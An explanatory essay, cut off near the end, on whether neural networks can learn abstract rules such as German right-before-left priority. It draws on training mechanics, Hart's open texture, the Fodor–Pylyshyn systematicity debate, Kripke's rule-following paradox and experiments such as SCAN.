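# Whether neural networks can learn abstract rules and legal concepts such as right of way

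## What separates a rule from a visual category

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of from instructions written by a programmer. They are good at recognising things, such as spoken words or traffic signs, but it is less settled whether they can also learn abstract rules, particularly legal rules about what people owe each other. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued about this since the 1980s, and it became a practical question when engineers began to train cars on recordings of human driving.

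Traffic law is convenient for studying the question because it contains both visual categories and rules. A driver recognises a stop sign but has to work out right of way, the legal priority of one road user over another where their paths conflict.

### How a network learns from examples

A network that classifies images receives each image as a list of numbers giving the strength of each colour at each point. The numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function and sends the output to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for each possible label.

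At the start the weights are random, and so are the answers. Training then uses images to which people have attached labels, say "stop sign". For each image the training program computes how wrong the output was. A common measure is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. L is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Calculus gives, for every weight w, the rate at which L rises or falls as w changes, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

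w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. After training on enough images, the network labels photographs outside the collection without anyone specifying that a stop sign has eight sides.

Training lowers a network's error on the training examples, and the network can learn to use any feature that helps lower it. If every stop sign in the training images stood in front of a hedge, a hedge would raise the probability the network gives to "stop sign". A feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right is called a shortcut. Researchers look for shortcuts with out-of-distribution tests, which use cases that differ systematically from the training cases, in this example stop signs without hedges and hedges without stop signs.

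Language models learn from text in the same way. The example is a passage and the label is the next word or fragment of a word, so the text supplies its own labels. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. Usually one network converts the image into the kind of number lists the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the image and text together. A model that also outputs control actions, such as steering and throttle, is a vision-language-action model.

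### One crossing, several answers

"Stop sign" is a perceptual category, a class whose members people or machines can recognise from how they look or sound. To identify a stop sign, a classifier needs only the part of the image that shows the red octagon. The classification does not depend on who is looking or what else is on the road.

Now take a crossing with no signs or lights. Germany applies priority to the right there. In the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), the federal road code, the rule is in section 8: at crossings and junctions, whoever comes from the right has priority. The section adds two exceptions, one for places where priority signs regulate the matter and one for vehicles that come out of a field or forest track. In simple logic, with ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule for two vehicles x and y at a junction j is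 roughly this:

Approaches(x, j) ∧ Approaches(y, j) ∧ RightOf(y, x) ∧ ¬Governed(x, y, j) ∧ ¬Exception(x, y, j) → MustYield(x, y)

Vehicle x must yield to vehicle y if both approach the junction, y is to the right of x, no sign or signal governs the pair, and no exception applies. An engineer could write this rule into a car's software. Writing a rule into a system in code or logic, instead of having the system learn it from examples, is called explicit encoding.

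Suppose drivers must yield to cars on their right, and car A arrives at an intersection from the south while car B arrives from the east. A faces north, so B is on its right and A must wait. B faces west with A on its left and nobody on its right, so it may go. Even with a photograph of the scene from above, no one can say whether "the driver" has right of way without knowing which driver is meant. If car C then arrives from the north, on B's right, B must wait for C, although neither A nor B has moved and B looks the same as before.

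An abstract rule is stated over roles, or variables, and holds whatever things fill them. Assigning a thing to a role is called variable binding. The conditions of the formula are true with A as x and B as y, but false if the two are swapped. Critics of neural networks built their systematicity argument on swaps of this kind. In priority rules, a vehicle's appearance is almost irrelevant. According to 123fahrschule's *Grundregel, Vorfahrt & Verkehrsregelungen* (2023), a booklet for learner drivers, the rules cover every vehicle, with or without a motor, whatever its size or speed, and under right-before-left only the direction a vehicle comes from matters, whichever way it is heading.

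The right-before-left rule applies at unmarked intersections because signs are missing, so there may be nothing there to indicate it, and people who haven't learned the rule can't see it. In the U.S. Army's *Stay safe driving*, Michael Leyba of a garrison's driver training and testing station in Germany says the biggest weakness the station sees is that people don't know this rule.

The contrast is less clear when the network sees the crossing through a camera behind car A's windscreen instead of from above. In the rule that x must wait for a car on its right, x is then always A, the car with the camera. "There is a car on the right" is almost visible in the image, and a network that brakes whenever a vehicle appears in the right half will handle the simplest crossings correctly without having to work out which car is x. The network has difficulty when it must predict what other cars will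 do. To know that B is about to wait for C, it must apply the same rule with B as x, from a position where it has no camera.

### When the rule gives way

If a police officer in the middle of the crossing waves A through, A should go, even though B is still on A's right. Under section 36 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz text, police signals take precedence over all other orders and rules. Section 37 places traffic lights above priority signs, and section 39 places signs above the general rules. Section 38 obliges everyone else to clear the way at once for an ambulance with blue lights and siren, whichever side it comes from.

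Right-before-left is therefore a defeasible rule, one that applies unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. Here, however, one added fact, the officer's signal to A to drive on, cancels the conclusion. A further fact can restore it. A traffic light overrides right-before-left, but according to 123fahrschule, when the light is off or flashing yellow, the signs apply, and where there are no signs, right-before-left applies. A network that had learned to ignore traffic from the right whenever a traffic light is present would be wrong there.

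Another case in the booklet shows why the formula depends on whether a sign governs the *pair*. Where a priority road bends at a junction, signs require drivers from both minor roads to yield to traffic on the priority road. The signs don't settle which of these two drivers goes first, so right-before-left applies between them even though the junction has signs.

The term ¬Exception in the formula also covers several cases. Section 8 contains two exceptions, section 10 adds drivers who come out of a property, out of a pedestrian zone or over a dropped kerb, and section 11 forbids everyone, even drivers with priority, to enter a blocked crossing. Drivers presume that no exception applies until something suggests one, rather than checking the whole list at every corner.

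If a fourth car, D, arrives from the west, all four approaches are full and the rule cannot decide who goes first. D is on C's right, and A is on D's right. If the approaches are numbered 0 to 3 counter-clockwise, the approach to the right of x is x + 1 modulo 4. With three cars or fewer, at least one has an empty approach on its right and can start, but with four, every driver must wait for the car on the right. Section 8 has no provision for this case.

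123fahrschule advises one driver to give up priority with a clear hand signal to the car on the left. If A waves D on, D goes first, then C, then B, and A goes last. Section 11 lets a driver rely on such a waiver only after reaching an understanding with the person who makes it. Engineers who simulate traffic have run into the same deadlock. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) cites a result from the theory of concurrent systems that deterministic choices alone cannot avoid such deadlocks. It therefore lets a vehicle that has detected the deadlock accelerate with a probability of 0.25, which eventually breaks the symmetry. According to *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), human drivers usually probe whether they can go first, and the paper's simulated cars do the same at random.

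Knowing a right-of-way rule includes knowing when not to rely on it. One question in the German theory test, which the practice site *Ready for the test, in the fast lane* reproduces, concerns a crossing where the driver cannot tell at once who has priority. The correct answer is to wait, watch and, if necessary, come to an understanding with the other road users. Driving by right-before-left is one of the wrong answers.

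### Norms and open texture

If A cuts in front of B instead of waiting, a prediction that A would wait was wrong, but the rule is still valid and A has broken it. The rule is therefore a norm, a standard of what people ought to do. What road users do can differ systematically from what they ought to do. 123fahrschule warns that many cyclists on a path to the driver's right do not know that they have priority, and may wait. A recording of such crossings could show bicycles waiting for cars, even though the law requires the cars to wait.

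Legal rules can also be hard to apply because their wording is vague. Under section 8, a driver who must yield may proceed only if the other driver will be neither endangered nor "materially" hindered, but it is unclear whether making the other driver lift a foot off the accelerator counts. Open texture is this vagueness of legal terms at their edges, where the wording does not settle whether a case is covered. The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in a 1958 passage that appears in Harvard's *legal theory*. A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart wrote that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases".

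Hart returned to the subject in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Bix (1991) traces the idea to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Hart wrote in that chapter that law must mostly refer to classes of people, acts and things, so it depends on a widespread ability to recognise particular cases as instances of those classes. Rules therefore depend on categories. For example, a person must be able to tell a road from a forest track to apply section 8.

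In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert finds close similarities between open texture and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, in which people sort things by how much they resemble a typical example. If that is right, vague edges do not separate rules from visual categories, which also have borderline cases, such as a stop sign half covered in snow. Neural networks are good at judging degrees of this kind of resemblance.

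*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent, used a counterexample to insist that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. Fuller's example was a working army truck that local patriots want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a typical vehicle, but it is doubtful that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. On Fuller's view, a learner also needs some grasp of the rule's purpose, which resemblance to earlier cases may not supply.

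### Four tests of having learned a rule

Suppose a network gets A and B right. Whether it has learned section 8 depends on which of four separate requirements we set.

The mildest test, the ordinary-case test, requires the system to be right on ordinary cases, including ones it has not met before. Siddig and Georges (2026), in *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models*, ran such a test on the German road code. They trained nine language models to judge whether an answer to a traffic-law question is correct, given the source paragraph, and tested them on ten paragraphs kept out of training. The best model had a macro-F1 score of 0.864, where 1 is perfect. But their sample correct answer for section 8 repeats the source sentence almost word for word, while the sample wrong answer has slower vehicles yield to faster ones, so a model could tell the two apart by counting the words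 each shares with the source.

A decoupling test checks whether a system still answers correctly when a rule and its usual correlates would lead to different answers. Human learners can also take shortcuts based on these correlates. 123fahrschule warns them that they may wrongly feel they have priority on a straight, well-built road, or where the side street is narrow and in poor condition. A tester would give priority to the car on the run-down street and see whether the system's answer changes. The strictest version is a rationale test, a test set in which the outcome depends on one condition of a known rule, to show whether the system learned that condition. For example, it could include the same scene twice, with the traffic light working in one and off in the other.

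Both of these tests concern only outputs. The mechanism test requires that something inside the network represents the roles, such as a pattern of activity for "the one on the right" that can attach to B in one scene and to D in another. Researchers can check for this with causal intervention, which means changing a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If B is on A's right and D is on A's left, they could swap the two supposed role patterns, and the network should then have A wait for D instead of B. The test is useful because nobody can try every crossing, and a known mechanism is a reason to expect correct decisions at the untried ones. Lawful driving may not require such a representation, since a car that was right every time for unintelligible reasons would still obey traffic law.

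A system could pass all of these tests and still drive badly if what it can work out about section 8 doesn't affect its steering. The conduct test is whether the rule guides the system's driving even where most people break it. This is hardest for imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded human actions. If most drivers on the wide road ignore the side street, a system that copies them faithfully will too, and it would have to depart from its data to yield there. Counting who goes first is not enough to score this test, because section 11 requires a driver with priority to give it up when the situation demands. A car that brakes for someone who has just taken its right of way is therefore driving as the code prescribes.

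## Arguments in principle for and against learning rules from examples

Everyone in this debate accepts that a network can contain the right-before-left rule. A single unit is enough if someone has already worked out the conditions. The unit takes five inputs, each 1 or 0, for "x approaches", "y approaches", "y is to the right of x", "a sign or signal governs the pair" and "an exception applies". It adds the first three, subtracts the other two and outputs "x must yield" when the total reaches 3, which gives the right answer for all 32 combinations. As *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024) recounts, McCulloch and Pitts had argued by 1943 that neuron-like units can in principle compute any logical function. Universal approximation theorems, the first of which date from the late 1980s, show that a network with one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired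 over a bounded range of inputs, provided the layer has enough units.

These theorems leave open whether networks can learn rules, because they show only that some setting of the weights would produce the function, not that training will reach it rather than another setting that fits the examples equally well but goes wrong elsewhere. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, make a similar point about the transformer, the design behind current language models. Transformers are Turing complete, meaning that in principle they can carry out any computation a computer can. Someone could therefore program a transformer with a rule, but it doesn't follow that the transformer can learn a new one.

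The single unit's task was also easy, because its inputs arrived with the cars already assigned to x and y. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early trainable network, wrote in 1962 that a simple perceptron never abstracts relations such as "A above B" and can learn them only by rote, case by case. The psychologist Gary Marcus uses the passage as an epigraph in *Relations between Variables* (2003).

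### Systematicity and role binding

The best-known argument that networks lack something rules require comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Connectionism is the programme of explaining the mind by means of neural networks. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs".
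2. A mind that combines symbols according to a syntax is systematic by construction, since both sentences use the same parts and the same way of combining them.
3. A network either associates representations that have no internal structure, and then nothing guarantees that it can handle the second sentence if it can handle the first, or it works on structured representations, and then it merely implements a symbol system.
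4. So networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only as the hardware on which symbols run.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) calls this dilemma potentially devastating for connectionism. Chater and Oaksford objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that connectionists had never given up structured representation, and pointed to many attempts to build it into networks. The most influential method is Smolensky's tensor product, described in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). It binds a thing (the "filler") to a role by multiplication.

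The crossing from the previous section is enough to show how it works. Let x be the role of the car that must yield and y the role of the car on its right, and give each car and each role a pair of numbers:

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), x = (1, 1), y = (1, −1)

If a network simply added the vectors for the two cars, it would get (1, 1) whichever of them had to wait, and the roles would be lost. Smolensky's method multiplies every number in the filler by every number in its role, which gives a small table for each binding, and then adds the tables:

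A⊗x has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0)
B⊗y has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1)
The sum has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1)

With the cars swapped, the sum has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the two situations now look different. The network can also recover which car is on the right. It multiplies each row of the first sum by y, number by number, and adds the results within each row. The first row gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gives 1 + 1 = 2. Dividing both by 2, the product of y with itself, gives (0, 1), which is B. The same steps on the swapped sum give A.

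The alternative is a separate unit for every combination of role and filler, such as one for "B is on the right". Marcus calculates that 4 roles and 128 possible fillers would then need 512 units, compared with 23 in the tensor scheme. Separate units also cannot represent a new car in a role until someone adds a unit for it, whereas a tensor product needs only the new car's vector. But he points out that a tensor product only records who fills which role. Applying a rule to the result takes further machinery.

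Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that Smolensky has only shown how to implement symbols. That may be a serious objection to a theory of the mind, but it has little force against the claim that a network can learn right of way, because a network that implements the rule has the rule. The remaining question is whether ordinary training produces such structure when no designer has put it there. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, report that it does in the networks they examined, including seven large language models. When they replaced the networks' internal representations with tensor-product approximations, the networks' behaviour hardly changed.

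### Copying even numbers

Marcus (1998) argued in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* that the neural networks then popular in psychology could not explain how people extend universal relationships to arbitrary new items. To do the same, a network would have to generalise outside the space its training examples occupy, which those networks could not do. He suggested that an architecture that implements symbol manipulation might avoid this limitation.

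His standard example is copying. A network has four input units, an intermediate layer and four output units, and it trains on four pairs:

1010 → 1010
0100 → 0100
1110 → 1110
0000 → 0000

Read as binary numbers, these are all even. Asked what should follow 1111, people say 1111. The network generally outputs 1110.

The training procedure from the previous section explains why. The rate ∂L/∂w for a weight is the activity of the sending unit multiplied by an error passed back from the receiving unit. The last input is 0 in every example, so this product is always zero for the weights leading out of it, and training never changes them. For the output side, let p be the probability that the last output digit is 1. The target is always 0, so the loss for this digit is −log(1 − p), and its rate of change for each incoming weight is p times the activity of the sending unit. As long as activities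 aren't negative, every step lowers these weights or leaves them unchanged, and p falls towards 0 whatever the input. The other three outputs learn to copy, but this doesn't help the fourth, because the updates to its incoming weights use only its own error. All four outputs share the intermediate layer, but Marcus argues that this isn't enough, because the network still has to learn the weights into each output separately.

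A network can fail to extend a rule to new inputs even when training has used every input unit. Marcus tested this with a network whose fifth input switched it between copying the digits and inverting them. He trained it to invert all 16 possible inputs, so that every unit took both values, but to copy only even numbers. It still failed to copy 1111.

Marcus doesn't call this a malfunction, because the probability of a 1 in the last place is exactly zero in the training data and the network continues that pattern. But he objects to treating such a network as a model of people, and cites an experiment with seven-month-old infants. After hearing two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" with the pattern ABA, such as "ga na ga", the infants paid more attention to new syllables that broke the pattern than to ones that kept it.

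For a traffic version, suppose a network has separate inputs and outputs for each arm of a crossing, and the western arm was closed in every training example. The network might yield correctly on the other three arms, but nothing in its training would extend the rule to the western arm.

Elman, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), replied that an input the network has never used is like a kind of stimulus an animal has never perceived. Cats reared without horizontal stripes, for example, don't develop neurons that respond to horizontal edges. Infants who hear new syllables in a laboratory, by contrast, have already had months or years of experience with sound. Elman also trained a network to predict the next word on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never a direct object. After 5,000 training trials it still did not predict "boy" after "the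 girl talks to", but after 10,000 it did, because "boy" otherwise appeared in the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob". Marcus answered, correctly, that this was a different task, inside the training space and without a distinct output for each input. Elman's result still matters for traffic because much of the generalising a driver must do is of this kind. For example, a delivery van behaves like other vehicles, so it can take the roles they take.

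A network can avoid the copying problem in several ways. If one input unit carries the whole number as a quantity, the network learns to copy with a single weight of 1, although Marcus notes that it could never learn an arbitrary list such as a telephone directory. Alternatively, all positions can share weights, so that what the network learns from the first three columns also applies to the fourth. Transformers share weights across positions and also let information at one position direct attention to another. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare this to a computer looking up an address in memory, and mention components in trained language models that copy almost regardless of content. A word that never occurred in training would still have an untrained vector, but language models mostly avoid this by splitting unfamiliar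 words into familiar fragments.

Changing the training data also works. The crude method is to include some odd numbers. Another is meta-learning, in which developers train a network on many small tasks, each with its own examples and test, to get it to generalise from the examples to the test. If many of these tasks have a column that is constant in the examples but varies in the test, training encourages the network to treat columns alike.

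Griffiths and colleagues concede that newer architectures alone did not solve the problem, since training on perfectly systematic data has not reliably led to systematic generalisation. Addition illustrates the difficulty well because longer numbers require the same rule. In tests by Barman and colleagues, models were almost perfect up to the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer numbers. Of six remedies from the literature, many extended the range but none eliminated the sharp drop. Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had the rule would get worse gradually, as memory or precision ran out. That seems a fair test for models trained on sums alone, and one could apply it to crossings with more and more cars.

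### Abstraction from experience

The philosopher Cameron Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) offers the most developed positive account of how networks get from examples to general ideas. It starts from a puzzle in John Locke's work. The general idea of a triangle has to cover right-angled, equilateral and lopsided triangles, so Locke wrote that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley found this absurd. David Hume thought that people reason with particular triangles instead, and that they choose suitable ones using "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

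Buckner's answer, which he calls transformational abstraction, draws on convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images. Such a network slides a small filter across the picture to detect one feature, such as a vertical edge. A threshold lets only strong responses through. The network then pools neighbouring responses, which preserves the presence of an edge but discards its exact position. Later layers repeat this on the results of earlier ones, combining edges into angles and angles into shapes. This process removes what engineers call nuisance variation, such as differences in size, position and rotation. Two views of a chair that share hardly any pixels end up close together in the network's space of activity, and a view of a table ends up further away.

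This explains well how a network learns "stop sign", which is the same sign wherever it appears in the picture. It explains right of way less well, because right of way depends on the position of one car relative to another, and a network that discards position too early loses that information. Buckner did not claim that convolutional networks are enough for general intelligence. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, he defends a moderate empiricism in which abstract knowledge comes from experience with the help of general faculties such as memory, imagination and attention. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, praise the proposal but complain that he never states it formally, which makes it hard to derive testable predictions.

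Critics also cite tests of how networks handle properties and relations. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, collects results for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. In a 2023 study, CLIP got more than 92% right on descriptions such as "red cube". On relations such as "cube behind cylinder", it got 26.8% right on the training set and 0% on new combinations. In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues cited work in which vision-language models did about as well as people at checking whether a generated picture matched a description with several parts, though models still made mistakes in matching properties to objects. The CLIP results are evidence against CLIP's design and training data more than against learning from examples in general.

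Psychologists used to infer symbols in the mind from three abilities: combining known parts in new ways, producing novel structures without apparent limit, and learning from few examples. Griffiths and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that these abilities no longer show that a system works by manipulating symbols. Networks now have all three to a considerable degree. For example, about 67% of the sentences that the early language model GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training set. People are also less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, and both people and language models judge an argument's logical validity less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

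They argue that symbols are still useful for describing the problem a system solves, which the vision scientist David Marr distinguished from the steps by which the system solves it. On this view, section 8 of the German road code could correctly describe the problem at the crossing even if neither a driver nor a network contains anything like the formula. They add the qualification that modern networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics. Video of traffic is not obviously data of that sort.

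### Many rules fit the same examples

Buckner deliberately doesn't try to show how a network could have concepts in the sense that requires agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. Right of way is such a concept. If a learner has only examples, it's unclear where those standards could come from, and this is an old problem.

If the car on the right happened to arrive first in all 10,000 recorded crossings, every case fits both "yield to the right" and "yield to whoever arrives first". If car B later comes from the right a second after car A, the first rule requires A to wait and the second requires B to wait, and the record gives no basis for choosing between them.

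More varied data would separate these two rules, but other rules would still fit. The earlier unit with five yes-or-no inputs has 32 possible input combinations. If the examples cover 20 of them, each of the other 12 could have either answer, so 2¹² = 4,096 different rules agree with all the examples. A real crossing has many more than five conditions, including the date and the colour of the cars, so no finite record leaves only one possible rule.

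*Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's version of the paradox, that "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule". The philosopher Saul Kripke turned it into a challenge in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the steps. Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit both meanings. If she appeals to an instruction she has memorised, the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way. If she appeals to her dispositions, they include her mistakes and don't cover numbers too large for any brain to handle. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her settles which rule she was following.

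The argument applies to networks because training supplies only finitely many examples, and finitely many examples fit many rules. Success on the examples, or on any finite test, therefore doesn't show which rule a network has. Barman and colleagues draw this conclusion for language models, and it is a sound warning about benchmarks. It fails as an objection to networks in particular, because it applies equally to the woman who adds.

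Human learners do have practical advantages, because they favour some rules over others before they see any data. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. Someone who thinks of the number line may say "3,4 -> 5", and someone who goes by the characters may say "3,4 -> 3". Both guesses fit the example, so only a prior leaning, called an inductive bias, decides between them. Similarly, most learner drivers would not think of the rule "yield to the right unless it is a Tuesday". An untrained network has different biases from a person, but extensive training on text, or meta-learning, can give it new ones that may be closer to ours.

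Learner drivers also have instructors who tell them the rule and correct them. Kripke's own solution was that a continuation is correct because it survives correction by a community. Barman and colleagues argue that a speaker answers to an ongoing practice of this kind, while a model under test is compared only with a benchmark, a fixed record of judgments. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and argues that a machine can match the results of addition without following the rule, because following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others evaluate, correct and ask for justification.

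If that is right, it excludes isolated learners of any sort, but it may not exclude a network whose developers retrain it after complaints, or a car that a regulator can order off the road. Philosophers may go on disputing whether such a system takes part in the practice or is merely subject to it, but a tester can find out what the car will do when B arrives second by staging the case.

### What drivers do and what they ought to do

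The remaining argument concerns the kind of data rather than the amount. Suppose 30% of recorded drivers roll through a stop sign without stopping, and a network trains to reproduce the recordings. If it gives rolling the probability p, its average loss is

L = −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

which is smallest where −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p) = 0, that is, at p = 0.3. A perfect imitator that picks its actions at random with these probabilities therefore rolls through three times in ten. More recordings of the same drivers only make the 0.3 more exact.

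Other ways of turning predictions into driving don't remove the difficulty. A car that always takes the most likely action would stop every time at this sign, where 30% of drivers roll through. That looks lawful, but the same car would never stop at a sign where 60% of drivers roll through. If the network instead predicts a speed and is trained to minimise the squared error, it learns the average speed. When 30% of drivers roll through at 10 km/h and the rest stop, the average is 3 km/h, which hardly anyone in the recordings drove.

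The argument against learning rules by imitation is that it rewards a system for matching what drivers did, and the recordings don't mark which actions were lawful. A rule's validity doesn't depend on how many people break it, so imitating conduct alone cannot teach a system the rule where it differs from habit. Kripke raised a similar objection to explaining meaning by dispositions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, to say that someone means addition by "plus" is to say that she *should* answer 125 to 68 + 57, not to predict that she *will*. A man who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19, has made a mistake, but a theory based only on his habits would imply that he had correctly performed some other operation.

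If its premises are accepted, the argument seems to me hard to resist, and the obvious fixes support it. Developers can delete the examples of drivers who rolled instead of stopping, or penalise rolling during training, but either way they must already know the rule and apply it to the data.

Text may supply the rules and verdicts that recordings of conduct lack. Statutes set out what drivers must do, driving schools explain the rules, courts cite them when they decide who was at fault, and people complain in writing about fines. Such texts often describe both the conduct and the verdict on it. For example, the 123fahrschule booklet warns that many cyclists wait although they have priority. A model trained on enough such text can learn that rolling through a stop sign is illegal even if every driver described in the text does it.

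The model is still learning a regularity, but in people's judgments instead of their driving. The earlier calculation still applies, so if 30% of the answers to some question about priority are wrong, a model that imitates them perfectly will be wrong 30% of the time. Context helps, because when a question cites the road code, the model imitates the answers of people who cite it. Developers can also use ratings to train a model towards correct answers. Together, these are probably enough for a model to learn what the law requires for most questions about ordinary crossings.

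Knowledge of the statute would not by itself make a car stop. If the car learned to steer and brake from recordings in which 30% of drivers roll through instead of stopping, that knowledge has to change its steering and braking, and nothing in the training on text ensures that it does. Engineers could rely on further training to make that connection, or they could write the rule into the car. Henry Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law, has examined this choice for traffic law.

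## Experiments with artificial rules in pictures, sequences and puzzles

Many rules can fit the same set of examples, and we can't work out from theory alone which one a network will learn. Traffic is poorly suited to testing this, because nobody can list everything that tends to go with having priority. Many researchers have therefore made up their own rules. They know the rule exactly, choose the training examples, and can hold back test cases in which following the rule gives the right answer but relying on its usual correlates doesn't.

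### Syllable patterns

In 1999, Marcus and his colleagues published an experiment on whether infants can learn an artificial rule, which he used to argue against the neural networks of the 1990s. Each seven-month-old heard 16 three-syllable sentences, three times each, all following one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The test sentences used new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) explains how two further experiments dealt with possible shortcuts. In the first experiment, the consonants followed a regular pattern of voicing, the difference between "d" and "t", and the infants could have learned that pattern instead of the rule. The second experiment removed the voicing pattern. The third compared ABB with AAB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not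 tell them apart just by noticing a repetition.

Marcus and his colleagues then trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and receives its own previous internal state as extra input, on the same sentences. The network learned to predict the next syllable in the training sentences but did badly on the new sentences. They concluded that it lacked variables.

Other modellers soon produced networks that could tell the patterns apart, though usually with help. Seidenberg and Elman first trained a network on 120 syllables to report whether each was the same as the one before. After further training on both ABA and ABB sentences, it gave outputs of 0.004 and 0.008 for two new ABA sentences, and 0.853 and 0.622 for two new ABB sentences. Marcus objected that the training signal was itself the rule "if X equals Y then 1, else 0". Seidenberg and Elman rightly answered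 that an outside signal doesn't put symbolic operations into the network. But the infants had received no such signal, and each had heard only one of the patterns.

Altmann and Dienes kept training their network during the test, with some of its weights frozen. Its predictions were closer to the correct syllables when a sentence followed the familiar pattern. But Marcus pointed out that its most active output unit, its best guess, switched back and forth between the two patterns. Dominey and Ramus reproduced the infants' result only after they added a short-term memory and a component that checks whether the current syllable is already in it. Alhama and Zuidema observe that this amounts to assuming that infants are born with a repetition detector.

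It now seems doubtful that infants can do the task. Marcus and his colleagues had found the effect in at least 15 of the 16 infants in each experiment. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in 30 laboratories with 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months, using new syllables that speakers of many languages can tell apart. The infants looked equally long whether or not a sentence followed the familiar pattern, and the data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) had already failed to find the effect in Dutch infants with the original syllables. However, a meta-analysis of 91 earlier studies found a small average effect, so infants may manage the task under some conditions.

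Marcus may therefore have held networks to a standard that infants don't meet. The simple recurrent network still can't do what any adult can, which is to complete "wo fe …" after reading "ga ti ga" and "li na li". But infants' performance no longer gives a reason to think that a learner must start with variables to acquire this ability. Visser and colleagues note that their result doesn't resolve the dispute between symbolic and statistical accounts.

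### Recombining commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, replaced syllables with instructions. Their data set, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each has exactly one correct sequence of actions:

jump left → LTURN JUMP

jump thrice → JUMP JUMP JUMP

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

The rule for "twice" is that "x twice" means doing x two times, whatever x is. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent network and varied which commands they held back for the test.

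In a test on a random fifth of the commands, held back from training, the best network translated 99.8% correctly. One network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. Accuracy was much lower when the held-back commands differed systematically from the training commands. When training commands required at most 22 actions and test commands required between 24 and 48, the best score was 20.8%.

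Another experiment resembles a driver meeting an unfamiliar kind of vehicle for the first time. In training, the networks saw "jump" only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in all their combinations. On held-back commands such as "jump twice", the best network scored 1.2%. When Lake and Baroni treated "turn left" in the same way, the best score was 90.3%. The networks did better on "turn left" because many other commands, such as "walk left", also require a left turn, so they had often produced LTURN within a longer answer, whereas they had produced JUMP only in reply to "jump" alone. Marcus's copying network failed on the last digit for a similar reason.

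Even when networks scored well, they were not using anything like the rule. One network that did well with "turn left" could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Accuracy rose gradually with more "jump" examples. After training on 8 combined commands, the network got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had the rule for "twice" would not have needed any of these examples. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. That is a reason to distrust high scores on SCAN, but it does not account for a score of 1.2%.

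Lake and Baroni later removed most of this failure by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they used meta-learning to train a small, standard transformer on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, some solved examples and some new instructions. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to work out what the words meant from the examples it was given.

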